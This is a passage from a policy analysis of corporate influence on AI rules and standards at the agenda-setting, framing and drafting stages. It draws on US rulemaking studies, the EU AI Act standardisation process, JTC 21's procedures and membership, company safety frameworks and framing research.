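1. Companies have substantial contact with agencies before a proposal exists.
2. This contact changes what agencies propose, or whether they propose anything.
3. Most of what the proposal contains survives the later stages.
4. Companies could not have won the same points later.

The EPA records leave little doubt that companies have early contact, at least on technical rules. Early contact probably also changes some proposals, given Yackee's results and the wider pattern that Acs and Coglianese found. It is less clear how often companies cause these changes, because many of the successful early lobbyists in Yackee's study were public officials.

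How much of a proposed rule survives depends on whether one measures its text or its effect. Agencies turn down most substantive requests, and the courts discourage them from making large changes to proposals. But a short exemption can remove most of a rule's effect while leaving nearly all of its text in place. If the EPA kept every emission limit in a proposal but exempted the largest plants, a count of provisions would show almost no change.

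None of the studies tests whether companies could have won the same points later. In the invented standard for hiring software, they could have defeated two requirements at either stage, and the same may be true of the EPA's rules. Industry obtained many changes through comments, which suggests that it could have recovered some early losses. But the early talks may already have settled the important questions and left only smaller ones for the comments. To find out, researchers would need cases in which companies lost early access but could still lobby later.

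The effect sizes are also hard to compare because each study uses a different unit. Yackee estimated the chance that an agency moves in a preferred direction, Shapiro counted accepted requests, and Haeder and Yackee measured changes in text. A 24-point increase in the first measure can't sensibly be compared with a 0.6-point increase in the last.

A newer study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, comes closer to a common scale. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, the researchers used a language model to extract about 395,000 positions from comment letters, then checked whether each agreed with the SEC's proposal and with the eventual outcome. This lets them compare firms, investors and experts at two stages on the same measure. The measure still records agreement rather than influence, and the study does not cover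 implementation because it ends at the decision to adopt or drop a rule.

The US evidence so far supports the view that early lobbying can work and that studies of public comments alone will miss it. It does not show that early lobbying works better than late lobbying. Yackee says the most important decisions may come before a rule is proposed, but that the findings do not show whether they do.

### What applies to AI standards

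Companies probably have the same informational advantage in standards committees, which also need technical knowledge when they start writing. A consumer group with two staff will find it difficult to take part in the years of work before a public draft. Time pressure could add to the companies' advantage. Wagner and colleagues suggest that court deadlines may have made the EPA more dependent on industry, because it had to finish complicated rules quickly. The European AI standards are also late, and a committee in a hurry has good reason to accept a workable text from whoever offers one.

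The legal pressure to settle everything early applies less to AI standards. US agencies must respond to comments and may have to defend their answers in court, so they avoid large departures from a published proposal. Companies can also back up a comment with a credible threat to sue. Private standards committees do not face the same threat, and NIST's consultations on AI lead to voluntary guidance rather than binding rules. An early draft of an AI standard may therefore be easier to change than a proposed US regulation, so there is less reason to treat the first text as decisive.

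The Commission checks harmonised standards before citing them, which gives companies one more official to persuade, as White House review does. However, OMB can press an agency to change its own rule, while the Commission is checking a private committee's text.

US agencies and standards committees differ most in how they make decisions. A US agency can listen to everyone and then overrule them. Standards committees work by consensus, so members look for a text that no important group continues to oppose. A company's expert can hold up a clause by objecting repeatedly, whereas someone who comments on a US rule depends on the agency to agree. Company input during drafting may therefore matter more in standards bodies than the US studies suggest. Consumer groups and trade unions can also hold up clauses, if they can afford to keep attending the meetings.

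## Agenda-setting: deciding what AI standards will cover

A committee can only standardise what somebody has put on its agenda. The argument that company input matters most at this stage goes roughly as follows:

1. Authorities and committees fix the scope of a standard early.
2. They rarely add later what they left out at the start.
3. Companies are best placed to supply the first proposals, because they know the technology and can spare the staff to write them.
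4. Company input therefore matters most in agenda-setting.

The second premise is plausible because adding a topic halfway through means finding new experts, devising new tests and reopening agreements that took months to reach. But the conclusion also assumes that companies could not win the same points during drafting or implementation. Studies of early lobbying on US rules did not establish this. The AI cases are less well documented and are more useful for checking the first three premises.

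### The Commission's ten topics

The European Commission wrote the formal agenda for the AI Act's standards in a standardisation request. The current version, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten topics: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules). The list follows the Act, which the Commission also proposed, almost article by article. A company that wanted to add or remove a topic would have done better to lobby on the Act, before the request existed.

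The Commission also chose who would write the standards, a decision in which industry's requests are visible. The EU recognises three European standards bodies: CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI, which companies can join directly instead of through a national member. A draft from May 2022 named all three, according to Table.Media's *AI* (2022). Frost (2022), writing on ETSI's behalf in *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reported that ETSI was preparing to coordinate comments on the draft.

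The December version of the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request* (2022) left out ETSI. In *Standardisation Request AI* (2022), Bitkom, the German IT industry's association, welcomed the early start on AI standards but said it was "highly concerned" about the exclusion. The Commission did not put ETSI back. CEN and CENELEC only have to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, for instance on cybersecurity and testing.

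An industry association made a specific request at the earliest stage and did not get it, possibly because the Commission wanted to limit the influence of large companies. In its February 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission had complained that some multinationals held too many votes in ETSI.

Before replacing the request in 2025, the European Commission consulted the standards bodies, the AI Board of member state representatives, and the stakeholder organisations that receive EU funding. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission names four such organisations, which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Large AI developers were not on the list of those consulted, although they could comment through the standards bodies or lobby officials informally.

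Companies will have a more formal voice in future requests because the Act requires the Commission to consult an Advisory Forum, which did not yet exist in June 2025. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum held its second meeting in November 2026 and elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial members.

### How firmly the list fixed the scope

The evidence supports the first two premises well for the list of topics. The Commission issued its original request in May 2023, over a year before the Act became law. The European Parliament research service notes that the final Act had a chapter on general-purpose models that the 2021 proposal lacked. The Commission could have added standards for these models when it replaced the request in 2025, but it instead updated the legal references and deadlines and said that the scope should stay the same.

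The Act relies on the code of practice for these models, so the Commission had less need to ask for standards, and it would be a mistake to read the omission as a company victory or even as simple inertia. The Commission has also left itself room to change its mind. The 2025 request requires CEN and CENELEC to tell it promptly if they think the scope needs adapting.

A fixed list of topics still leaves most of the difficult choices open. On accuracy, for example, the standards must ensure an "appropriate level" and must require providers to select, declare and measure their own metrics. A company that makes hiring software therefore knows that a standard on accuracy is coming, but not how many suitable applicants its software may wrongly reject.

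The scope of individual standards changed during drafting. In autumn 2025, two and a half years after the first request, JTC 21 approved new scopes for two standards, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. That December, a working group was still clarifying which organisations the risk management standard would apply to. The first premise is therefore true of the topics but much less true of what each standard covers within its topic.

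### The pause on new work

On 30 September 2025, the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC postponed every new AI proposal without a direct link to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The aim was to help JTC 21 deliver the overdue standards. Work on these proposals could begin only once the responsible working group had dealt with comments from the public consultation on the requested standards.

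Some experts in JTC 21 were unhappy with this decision and other emergency measures that followed in October, and the committee's chair drew up a plan to address their concerns. The Commission supported the board.

The pause is good evidence for the second premise, since it turned a reluctance to add topics into a rule. It does not support the third, because companies proposing new standards had to wait like everyone else. A public authority had set the priorities, and the standards bodies protected them against proposals from the market.

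Standards bodies can also take up postponed work later. JTC 21 had set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks to finish the risk management standard sooner. ETUC reported in its December 2025 edition that the working group planned to take up the catalogue in 2026. A shortage of time explains the postponement without any pressure from companies. The delay may still matter, because a company might be able to comply with the risk management standard without using a catalogue published separately.

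How the Commission chooses topics has received less scrutiny than how the committees write standards. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the standards go through meaningful review before the Commission approves them. Its suggestions concern the openness of the standards bodies rather than the Commission's contacts before it writes a request.

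### An international standard that the Commission refused

On quality management, CEN and CENELEC could start from ISO/IEC 42001, which was available from December 2023. Companies could already get certified to it. A committee that is running late has good reason to use an existing text. If early proposals usually win, CEN and CENELEC should have adopted this one.

The Commission allows CEN and CENELEC to build on international standards only where these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. It refused ISO/IEC 42001 partly because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently. The standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation considers in relation to its own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm.

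For a company that sells hiring software, the possible loss of a big customer is a risk in the first sense but not the second. Wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant is a harm under the Act's definition whether or not it affects the company's objectives. The definitions differ less in practice because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their systems affect people, but the Commission still considered the differences "foundational".

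The draft of EN 18286, the replacement for the refused ISO/IEC 42001, has an annex that maps its requirements to those of ISO/IEC 42001. Most organisations can therefore adapt their existing systems rather than rebuild them, according to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. In November 2025 CEN and CENELEC also began consulting on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a separate European standard, which would not replace EN 18286 as the harmonised standard for the quality management duty.

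This case is better evidence of the advantage of an early text than of company influence, because an international committee wrote ISO/IEC 42001 and companies were only some of its participants. An authority can refuse to grant that advantage. Refusing was easier here because the Commission could check the standard against the Act's definition of risk and was prepared to wait for a new standard. An agency with a vaguer law or a closer deadline might well have accepted the existing text. For logging, JTC 21 was still relying on a draft led by ISO and IEC in late 2025.

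### Where safety frameworks came from

The best support for the third premise comes from the history of safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. The framework also describes how the company will test for the capability and lists the safeguards it must have in place before releasing a model that crosses the threshold.

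| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy; METR, a non-profit evaluator then called ARC Evals, publishes the general idea the same month |
| October 2023 | Six developers publish safety policies at the request of the UK government, which is about to host an AI summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at the Seoul AI summit to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks |
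| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice, whose signatories must write a framework if their models pose systemic risks |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks, takes effect |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act, with a similar requirement, is due to take effect |

The order of events suggests that companies supplied the template, but governments were involved within weeks of the first policy, and the idea did not come from companies alone. Lawmakers could also have found a similar model elsewhere, such as in Britain, which since 1992 has required operators of offshore oil installations to write a "safety case" explaining how they will control major hazards.

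In Britain, an offshore installation may not operate until a regulator has accepted its safety case. California requires AI developers to publish and follow their frameworks, but developers set their own thresholds and no regulator has to approve the framework first. In these respects, the California law is much closer to the companies' voluntary policies than to the rules for oil platforms.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety plans, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The law that California adopted a year later kept the published plans but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. This fits the view that lawmakers find it easiest to require what companies already do. It also suggests that companies had their influence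 after the agenda-setting stage, because the legislature had already passed the stricter requirements when the governor vetoed them.

Lawmakers did add some requirements of their own. New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California protects whistleblowers, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Under the EU code, a company's framework must state who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces such measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

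Companies probably shaped what these laws require, above all by establishing that developers write their own limits. The duty to write a safety plan is less likely to have depended on them. Lawmakers chose the template, but several companies were already using it and few detailed alternatives for AI existed.

### The red lines of 2019

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. One of them, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, helped draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger recalled that the list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and systems that people can no longer understand or control.

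In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) reported that the guidelines had no non-negotiable red lines left and called them "strongly industry-dominated". According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, another member, the consumer advocate Ursula Pachl, singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, saying she had made sure the term "red lines" was removed from the document. Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, declined to comment. A section on the long-term risks of highly intelligent systems was also removed.

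There is little doubt that the deletions happened. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, confirms that the final version omits text he had helped Metzinger prepare. The evidence that companies caused the deletions is weaker, because it comes mainly from two members who lost the argument. In extracts published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines a compromise he is not proud of, but still the best text on the subject in the world.

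The group removed the red lines from a text that already existed, so this episode is a case of influence on drafting, although critics often cite it as an example of companies controlling the agenda. It looks like agenda-setting only in relation to the AI Act, which the Commission proposed two years later and for which the guidelines were preparatory work. The same deletion can therefore count as late or early influence depending on the document, so comparing the stages requires choosing a document first.

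The loss also proved partly reversible. In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines came out, the same expert group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals. In 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its white paper on AI, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. But the Commission's 2021 proposal included a category of "unacceptable" risks, and the final Act bans several practices, including social scoring. A 2026 amendment added two more prohibitions, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

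Of the three red lines on Metzinger's list, only the one on scoring became law. The Act does not apply to military systems, including autonomous weapons, and it contains no general ban on systems that people cannot understand or control. The evidence for the second premise is therefore mixed. The ban on scoring returned and, unlike the guidelines, is legally binding, but this took five years and a new process in which elected politicians had the final say. In a standards committee, an excluded topic can return only if somebody starts a new standard or asks for a revision.

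### A company proposal for stricter rules

So far, companies have mostly appeared as opponents of strict requirements, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed some in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants US legislation to make developers of the most advanced models assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their labs. The legislation would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

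David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The plan could favor Anthropic, which already tests its models extensively and could afford outside evaluators that a new competitor might struggle to pay for. If officials then based their testing standard on Anthropic's existing practices, its rivals would have to adapt and Anthropic would not. A company could gain in these ways even if it sincerely believed in the danger.

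The argument against the charge is that the rules would also bind Anthropic. A government with the power to block risky training could use it on Anthropic, and a compulsory wait would most disadvantage whichever company is ahead. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Their support is weak evidence either way, since it could reflect a shared worry or the shared interest of established companies.

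The details of a bill would be better evidence than anyone's account of Amodei's motives. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it exempts most new competitors. A federal law with a similar threshold would be hard to explain as a way of keeping start-ups out. Sacks's accusation would be more convincing if the law also applied to small developers or let the largest companies define the tests. If capture means a policy outcome against the public interest, the term does not yet apply, because Congress has not adopted the plan.

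## Framing: how the description of a problem limits later choices

Social scientists use "framing" to mean stressing some features of an issue over others. Amodei and Sacks could agree on every clause of Amodei's plan and still describe it differently, because Amodei stresses the danger of the technology and Sacks stresses what a large company stands to gain. Framing can happen at any stage, but a description that people settle on early may determine which tests, experts and remedies seem relevant later.

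### Framing, agenda-setting and information

Suppose a committee is working on a standard for hiring software. Deciding whether to address unfair rejections at all is agenda-setting. If an engineer shows that one program rejects twice as many qualified women as men, the committee learns something new. If the engineer then calls the difference a data quality problem rather than discrimination, that is framing. The label adds no new facts, but it may lead the committee to look for a different solution.

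The three are harder to separate in practice. *We Need a CERN for AI* describes four stages by which an issue reaches the EU's formal agenda: someone raises it, turns it into specific demands, draws in other people and gets decision-makers to take it up. Turning an issue into demands requires describing it, so agenda-setting normally involves some framing.

Framing also overlaps with information and misinformation. *The Two Faces of Framing* (Baumgartner and Mahoney, 2007) quotes an IT industry lobbyist who opposed an EU plan to make companies store telecommunications data. The lobbyist talked frankly about jobs and money with telecoms officials, but with justice officials would "try to simulate my helplessness" and say that even the technical experts had no idea how to store the data. Stressing jobs is framing, but saying that nobody knows how to meet a requirement is a factual claim, and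 officials who cannot check it may drop a workable requirement.

Companies are supposed to contribute mainly information, but their written comments cite relatively little evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract citations and references from 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. This doesn't show that companies rely on framing instead, because an engineer can explain how a model works without citing anything.

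### Same facts, or different considerations

Equivalence framing means wording the same facts differently. *Washington* (Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which people chose between two treatments for lung cancer. Researchers told some people that 68 of 100 patients were alive a year after surgery, compared with 77 after radiation. They told others that 32 died within a year of surgery, compared with 23 after radiation. The odds were identical, but the people who heard about deaths chose radiation much more often.

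Emphasis framing means stressing some considerations over others. For example, supporters of nuclear power may compare its environmental effects with those of coal, while opponents talk about accidents and terrorist attacks. Someone who changes sides after hearing about terrorism may have been persuaded by a good argument they had previously overlooked, rather than tricked.

Framing in technical policy can reword the same fact or emphasise some considerations over others. A program that is right about 95% of applicants is wrong about one in 20, and a committee might find the second wording more alarming, but people who set thresholds for a living can presumably convert one figure into the other. Most disputes about AI rules involve emphasis, such as over the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Definitions can also favour one emphasis. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, relates risk to an organisation's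 own objectives.

Emphasis frames are hard to study because they usually follow from interests. A farmers' association talks about farming because it represents farmers, whether or not it has thought about tactics. If it then gets the policy it wants, the cause may be its argument, its votes or its money.

### One bias requirement, described in two ways

*Framing and the health policy process*, a review of health policy research, explains that frames affect what policymakers treat as fact, whom they accept as legitimate participants and which responses they rule out.

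In privacy law, for example, defining privacy as people's control over what they disclose makes a consent form the obvious remedy and makes a limit on how much data companies may collect seem beside the point. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman's finding that industry executives promoted this idea of privacy in more than 15 hearings of a single US Senate committee between 2015 and 2020.

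An invented case shows how the same thing could happen with bias in an AI standard. A company trains hiring software on complete and accurate records of 10,000 past applicants, half of them women. The software learns that employers tended to reject people with career gaps, so it marks such people down. An employer then uses it on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it shortlists 30% of the men and 18% of the women.

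If the standard treats bias as a statistical property of the data set, the company passes, because women make up half the records and the records contain no errors. If it treats bias as a question of discrimination law, the gap between 18% and 30% needs an explanation. Under EU law, a neutral-looking criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage counts as indirect discrimination, unless it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The employer would have to show that career gaps are a good enough indicator of how well people do the job.

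| | Bias as a property of the data set | Bias as discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do the records represent applicants accurately? | Does the software disadvantage women without good reason? |
| Tests | Each group's share of the records; missing entries; labelling errors | Shortlisting rates for women and men; whether career gaps predict performance; whether a fairer criterion would work as well |
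| Experts | Statisticians and data engineers | Discrimination lawyers, equality bodies, trade unions and occupational psychologists |
| Remedies | Collect more records, correct the labels or give some records more weight | Drop the criterion, stop using the software or compensate rejected applicants |

The statistical description has advantages. A company can run the tests before anybody loses a job, and another laboratory can repeat them. Discrimination law protects only certain groups, and whether a criterion is justified depends on the job, which a supplier of general hiring software may not know. A committee of engineers could choose the statistical description for these reasons without any company pushing for it.

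This framing also suits the company because it controls the data set, and the standard will not require it to drop a criterion that its customers like. Rejected applicants could still sue under discrimination law, but they would first have to find out what the software had done.

The AI Act leaves room to describe bias as a problem of data or of discrimination. It puts the duty to look for bias in its article on data, but that article also refers to discrimination prohibited by EU law. The people who scope and draft the standard therefore choose the description. If the committee recruits only statisticians because the scope mentions only data, its members may not think to compare shortlisting rates between groups of applicants.

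### An experiment on state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe one of the few experiments to test the framing of AI policy on policymakers. They published the full results in the *Policy Studies Journal* in 2023. In late 2021, working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar about AI.

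Some messages told a story, and others gave neutral, expert information with a fact sheet. A control message contained only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied the issue frame. Some messages covered economic and geopolitical issues, such as competition between the United States and China, while others covered social and ethical issues, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

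The researchers measured whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and expert information worked about as well. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control message, 13 in 100 would have responded to a story.

Legislators engaged as much with ethical messages as with economic ones, regardless of party. This comparison between issue frames is the more direct test of emphasis framing, because both sets of messages were about AI. The 30% figure compares a message about AI with a message about a think tank, so some of the increase may simply reflect interest in AI.

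The experiment does not show that framing changes rules either. A legislator who clicks on a story about a wrongful arrest may disagree with it, forget it or never vote on facial recognition. To affect a law, the story would have to change the legislator's view and then a bill or a vote, and enough colleagues would have to agree. The sender was also a think tank rather than a company with something to sell.

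Concerns can also gain attention at the national level without becoming central to policy. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of US federal AI policy, found that advocates of AI ethics had been remarkably successful in drawing attention to social and ethical concerns, but that these concerns became an addition to a traditional innovation policy.

### Frames in lobbying

Studies of lobbying measure something closer to policy outcomes, but without random assignment. Junk and Rasmussen (2018), in *Framing and lobbying success*, examined 50 policy issues in Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They coded newspaper articles to see whether each of more than 600 businesses, campaign groups, unions and other organisations argued in terms of safety, the economy, the environment or rights. They then checked which organisations got the outcome they wanted.

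An organisation's success depended on the framing of its "camp", meaning everyone who lobbied for the same position. The organisation's own framing had no significant effect. The predicted chance of success rose from 26% for the least united camps to 65% for the most united, and from 41% to 63% if the camp's main frame came to dominate the public debate.

The differences are large, but the frames may not have caused them. A camp may agree easily on one argument because the argument is good or the public already accepts it, and might then have won anyway. The 26% and 65% also come from the extremes of the data. If the result carries over to AI standards, a single company will gain little from a clever description of a problem, but an industry association that gets its members to use the same description may gain much more.

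Berry and colleagues studied how often anyone manages to change the terms of a debate. Their study was part of the US project on 98 issues, which found that money hardly predicted success. They interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials, then went back to one person per issue 18 to 24 months later and asked whether the arguments had changed. They also checked documents and press coverage.

Only four of the 98 issues had acquired a new frame, and in three of these the new argument joined the old ones without replacing them. For example, the debate over untaxed online sales had been about new taxes and lost revenue, and then shops began to argue that these sales were unfair to them. The only complete change concerned a telephone tax that dated from the Spanish-American War. Phone companies wanted Congress to abolish it, but legislators became reluctant to lose $5 billion a year because the economy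 had weakened, not because of lobbying.

Berry and colleagues think reframing is rare partly because opponents watch each other closely and fight back. Organisations also invest in evidence for their existing arguments, and allies have to agree on what to say. In Baumgartner and Mahoney's study, 66% of the 82 EU lobbyists didn't even adapt their arguments to their audience. Some had only one institution to persuade, and others worried about seeming manipulative.

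If frames seldom change, whoever supplies the first one could have a lasting advantage, which would be a good reason to think early company input matters. But Berry and colleagues could not study how issues first acquired their frames, because most of the issues were already well advanced by the time of the interviews. Their results are equally compatible with companies setting the terms at the start and with two evenly matched sides each preventing the other from doing so.

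### Who governs safety in three EU texts

EU documents show how descriptions of AI have changed. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compared the 2019 ethics guidelines, the AI Act and the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. They read each text closely and coded passages on eight dimensions, including the future promised, the risks identified and the actors given responsibility.

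The guidelines assign responsibility to developers, executives, regulators and citizens. The AI Act puts it mostly on the companies that provide or use AI systems, while individuals are asked to become "AI literate". Under the code, companies write their own safety frameworks, define which systemic risks are acceptable, monitor their models and report to the European Commission's AI Office. Oleart and Flores Moleón describe a gradual shift from treating ethics as a matter for public debate towards treating it as documentation. On their reading, the guidelines are the least industry-oriented of the three texts, although Metzinger called them industry-dominated.

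Lawmakers can make a company responsible without trusting it to govern, however. Traffic law makes drivers responsible for driving safely, but drivers don't set the speed limit. The duties that the AI Act places on providers are therefore weak evidence of trust in them. The code is better evidence because it lets companies define acceptable risk, though under official supervision.

Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that lobbyists for large technology companies have succeeded in making regulation look like a technical question. A comparison of finished texts can't establish that, because the texts differ in purpose as well as date. An ethics guideline can address citizens in general, while a product law has to name someone who can test and repair the product. Officials might also have chosen technical language because courts can apply it, or because their predecessors used it in other product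 laws. To show that companies caused the change to technical language, researchers would have to trace how officials wrote each text.

### Do rival frames cancel out?

Opponents can answer one frame with another, so framing may have little effect overall. If a company describes bias as a data problem and a trade union describes it as discrimination, the committee hears both and can judge for itself. Berry and colleagues' results are consistent with this. *Real, but Limited*, by Amsalem and Zoizner, combined 138 experiments on the public and found that framing had a real but limited effect.

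The reply is that standards committees hear few rival frames, because the work is technical and slow and the meetings are expensive to attend. Several studies support this indirectly. *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (Baumgartner and Leech, 2001) found that lobbying on 137 US issues was concentrated on a few of them. Eight issues attracted more than 300 groups each, while the less popular half accounted for under 3% of all lobbying. A clause on data sets in an AI standard is much more likely to resemble the neglected issues. Still, the median issue involved 15 groups, which is enough for a disagreement.

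Even public debate about AI policy can lack competing frames. Leach analysed six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and participants portrayed alternative approaches to regulation as anything from infeasible to anti-American. The subcommittee holding the hearings could invite anyone it liked, so cost alone cannot explain who spoke.

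The most relevant evidence is mixed. Boräng and Naurin used 144 interviews with European Commission officials and lobbyists, covering 55 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010, to study whose descriptions of the issues officials shared. They argue that narrow, self-interested frames do worse when more of the affected interests take part, which benefits civil society groups. That supports the reply, since many affected people never hear of a standards committee. But they also link more media coverage to a closer match between officials and business, because business dominates the coverage. At one level of coverage in their model, the predicted chance of a match with officials was 46% for civil society groups and 13% for businesses. Standards committees get very little press, which on this evidence should help civil society.

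None of these studies observed a standards committee, so the reply is plausible but unproven. JTC 21 does include consumer groups and trade unions, and one well-prepared expert may be enough to get the committee to consider discrimination.

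## Drafting in standards committees

JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act's standards, does most of its work in private. But its rules are public, so an outsider can work out who may act at each step and how much of the text anyone else can see.

### From working group to Official Journal

Five working groups share the drafting. In a working group, experts speak for themselves and their employers, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying. At plenary meetings, the experts form national delegations, and each delegation must follow the position that its country's "mirror committee" has agreed, for example at AFNOR in France or DIN in Germany. A company that makes hiring software can therefore press for a change through its engineer in the working group and again through its country's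 position. A multinational can join the mirror committee of every country where it has a branch.

When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body without joining it, according to ETUC's newsletter. The 34 national members also vote on the draft. The working group then reviews the comments, and the revised text normally returns to the national members for a Formal Vote. A harmonised standard also needs an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the law it supports.

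| Step | Who can act | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Working group writes the draft | Experts from national bodies and stakeholder organisations; Commission officials advise | Newsletters and progress summaries, but no drafts or minutes |
| Commission checks the draft | Commission officials | At most a short summary |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country can comment; national members vote | The draft, through national standards bodies |
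| Comment resolution | The working group | Progress summaries |
| Formal Vote | National members | The adopted standard, usually for sale |
| Citation | The Commission | The reference in the Official Journal, and a right of access to the text |

JTC 21 publishes more about its work than most such committees. Its newsletter has about 500 subscribers, and in autumn 2024 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, released a "dashboard" of several dozen projects, which he described as highly unusual for a standards committee. The dashboard listed a standard on bias as under way, for example, without identifying who had proposed which clause.

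### The argument for drafting

The case that company input matters most at this stage has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies supply most of the experts' time.
2. Consensus rules favour people who keep attending and keep objecting.
3. The details settled in drafting decide what compliance costs.
4. Company input therefore matters most in drafting.

The third premise is the easiest to accept. Suppose a supplier of hiring software releases an update every month, and a test for unequal error rates costs €5,000. A clause requiring the test before every release would cost the supplier €60,000 a year, while one requiring it annually would cost €5,000. Either clause could plausibly satisfy a law that requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy. If the committee writes that suppliers "should" run the test, rather than that they "shall", a supplier willing to ignore a recommendation pays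 nothing.

The difference between requirements and recommendations has already caused problems in JTC 21. An expert who sits on both JTC 21 and the international AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that international standards often contain only recommendations because technology companies lobby against requirements, as requirements "cost industry a lot of money". Recommendations do not help a company gain the presumption of conformity, so the expert thought the international texts contained too few requirements for Europe's purposes.

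The conclusion still does not follow from the premises alone, because scoping or implementation could matter more than drafting. The first two premises also need evidence, and there is disagreement over who the members of JTC 21 are, which bears on the first.

### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who said they were involved in JTC 21 or whom others clearly described as involved. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission instead cites a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025.

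| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Committee questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 people (38%) | Less than half, on the Commission's account |
| Consultancies | 24 people (17%) | No separate figure |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 people (16%) | Part of a combined majority with civil society, public authorities and independents |
| Civil society | 13 people (9%) | Part of the same majority |
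| Where the results are | Online, with the method | On CEN and CENELEC's internal platform |

Corporate Europe Observatory counts companies and consultancies together as 55% of the 143 people. The Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half. These figures can both be right about the same people, because a self-employed consultant might well choose "independent" on a questionnaire. Moving all 24 consultants out of the corporate group would leave companies with 38% and everyone else with 62%.

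Whether a consultant should be counted with the companies depends on the consultant's clients, whom consultants do not have to declare. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants on such contracts should be counted with the companies, but the case is less clear for those who advise hospitals or who attend to learn the standard before competitors do.

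Sampling could also explain the difference. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200, the search missed 57 of them. Companies and consultancies would then make up 39% of the committee if none of the missing people worked for one, and 67.5% if all of them did. The search may well have found too many consultants, because those who sell compliance advice can use a seat on JTC 21 to advertise, while civil servants gain less from mentioning theirs. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

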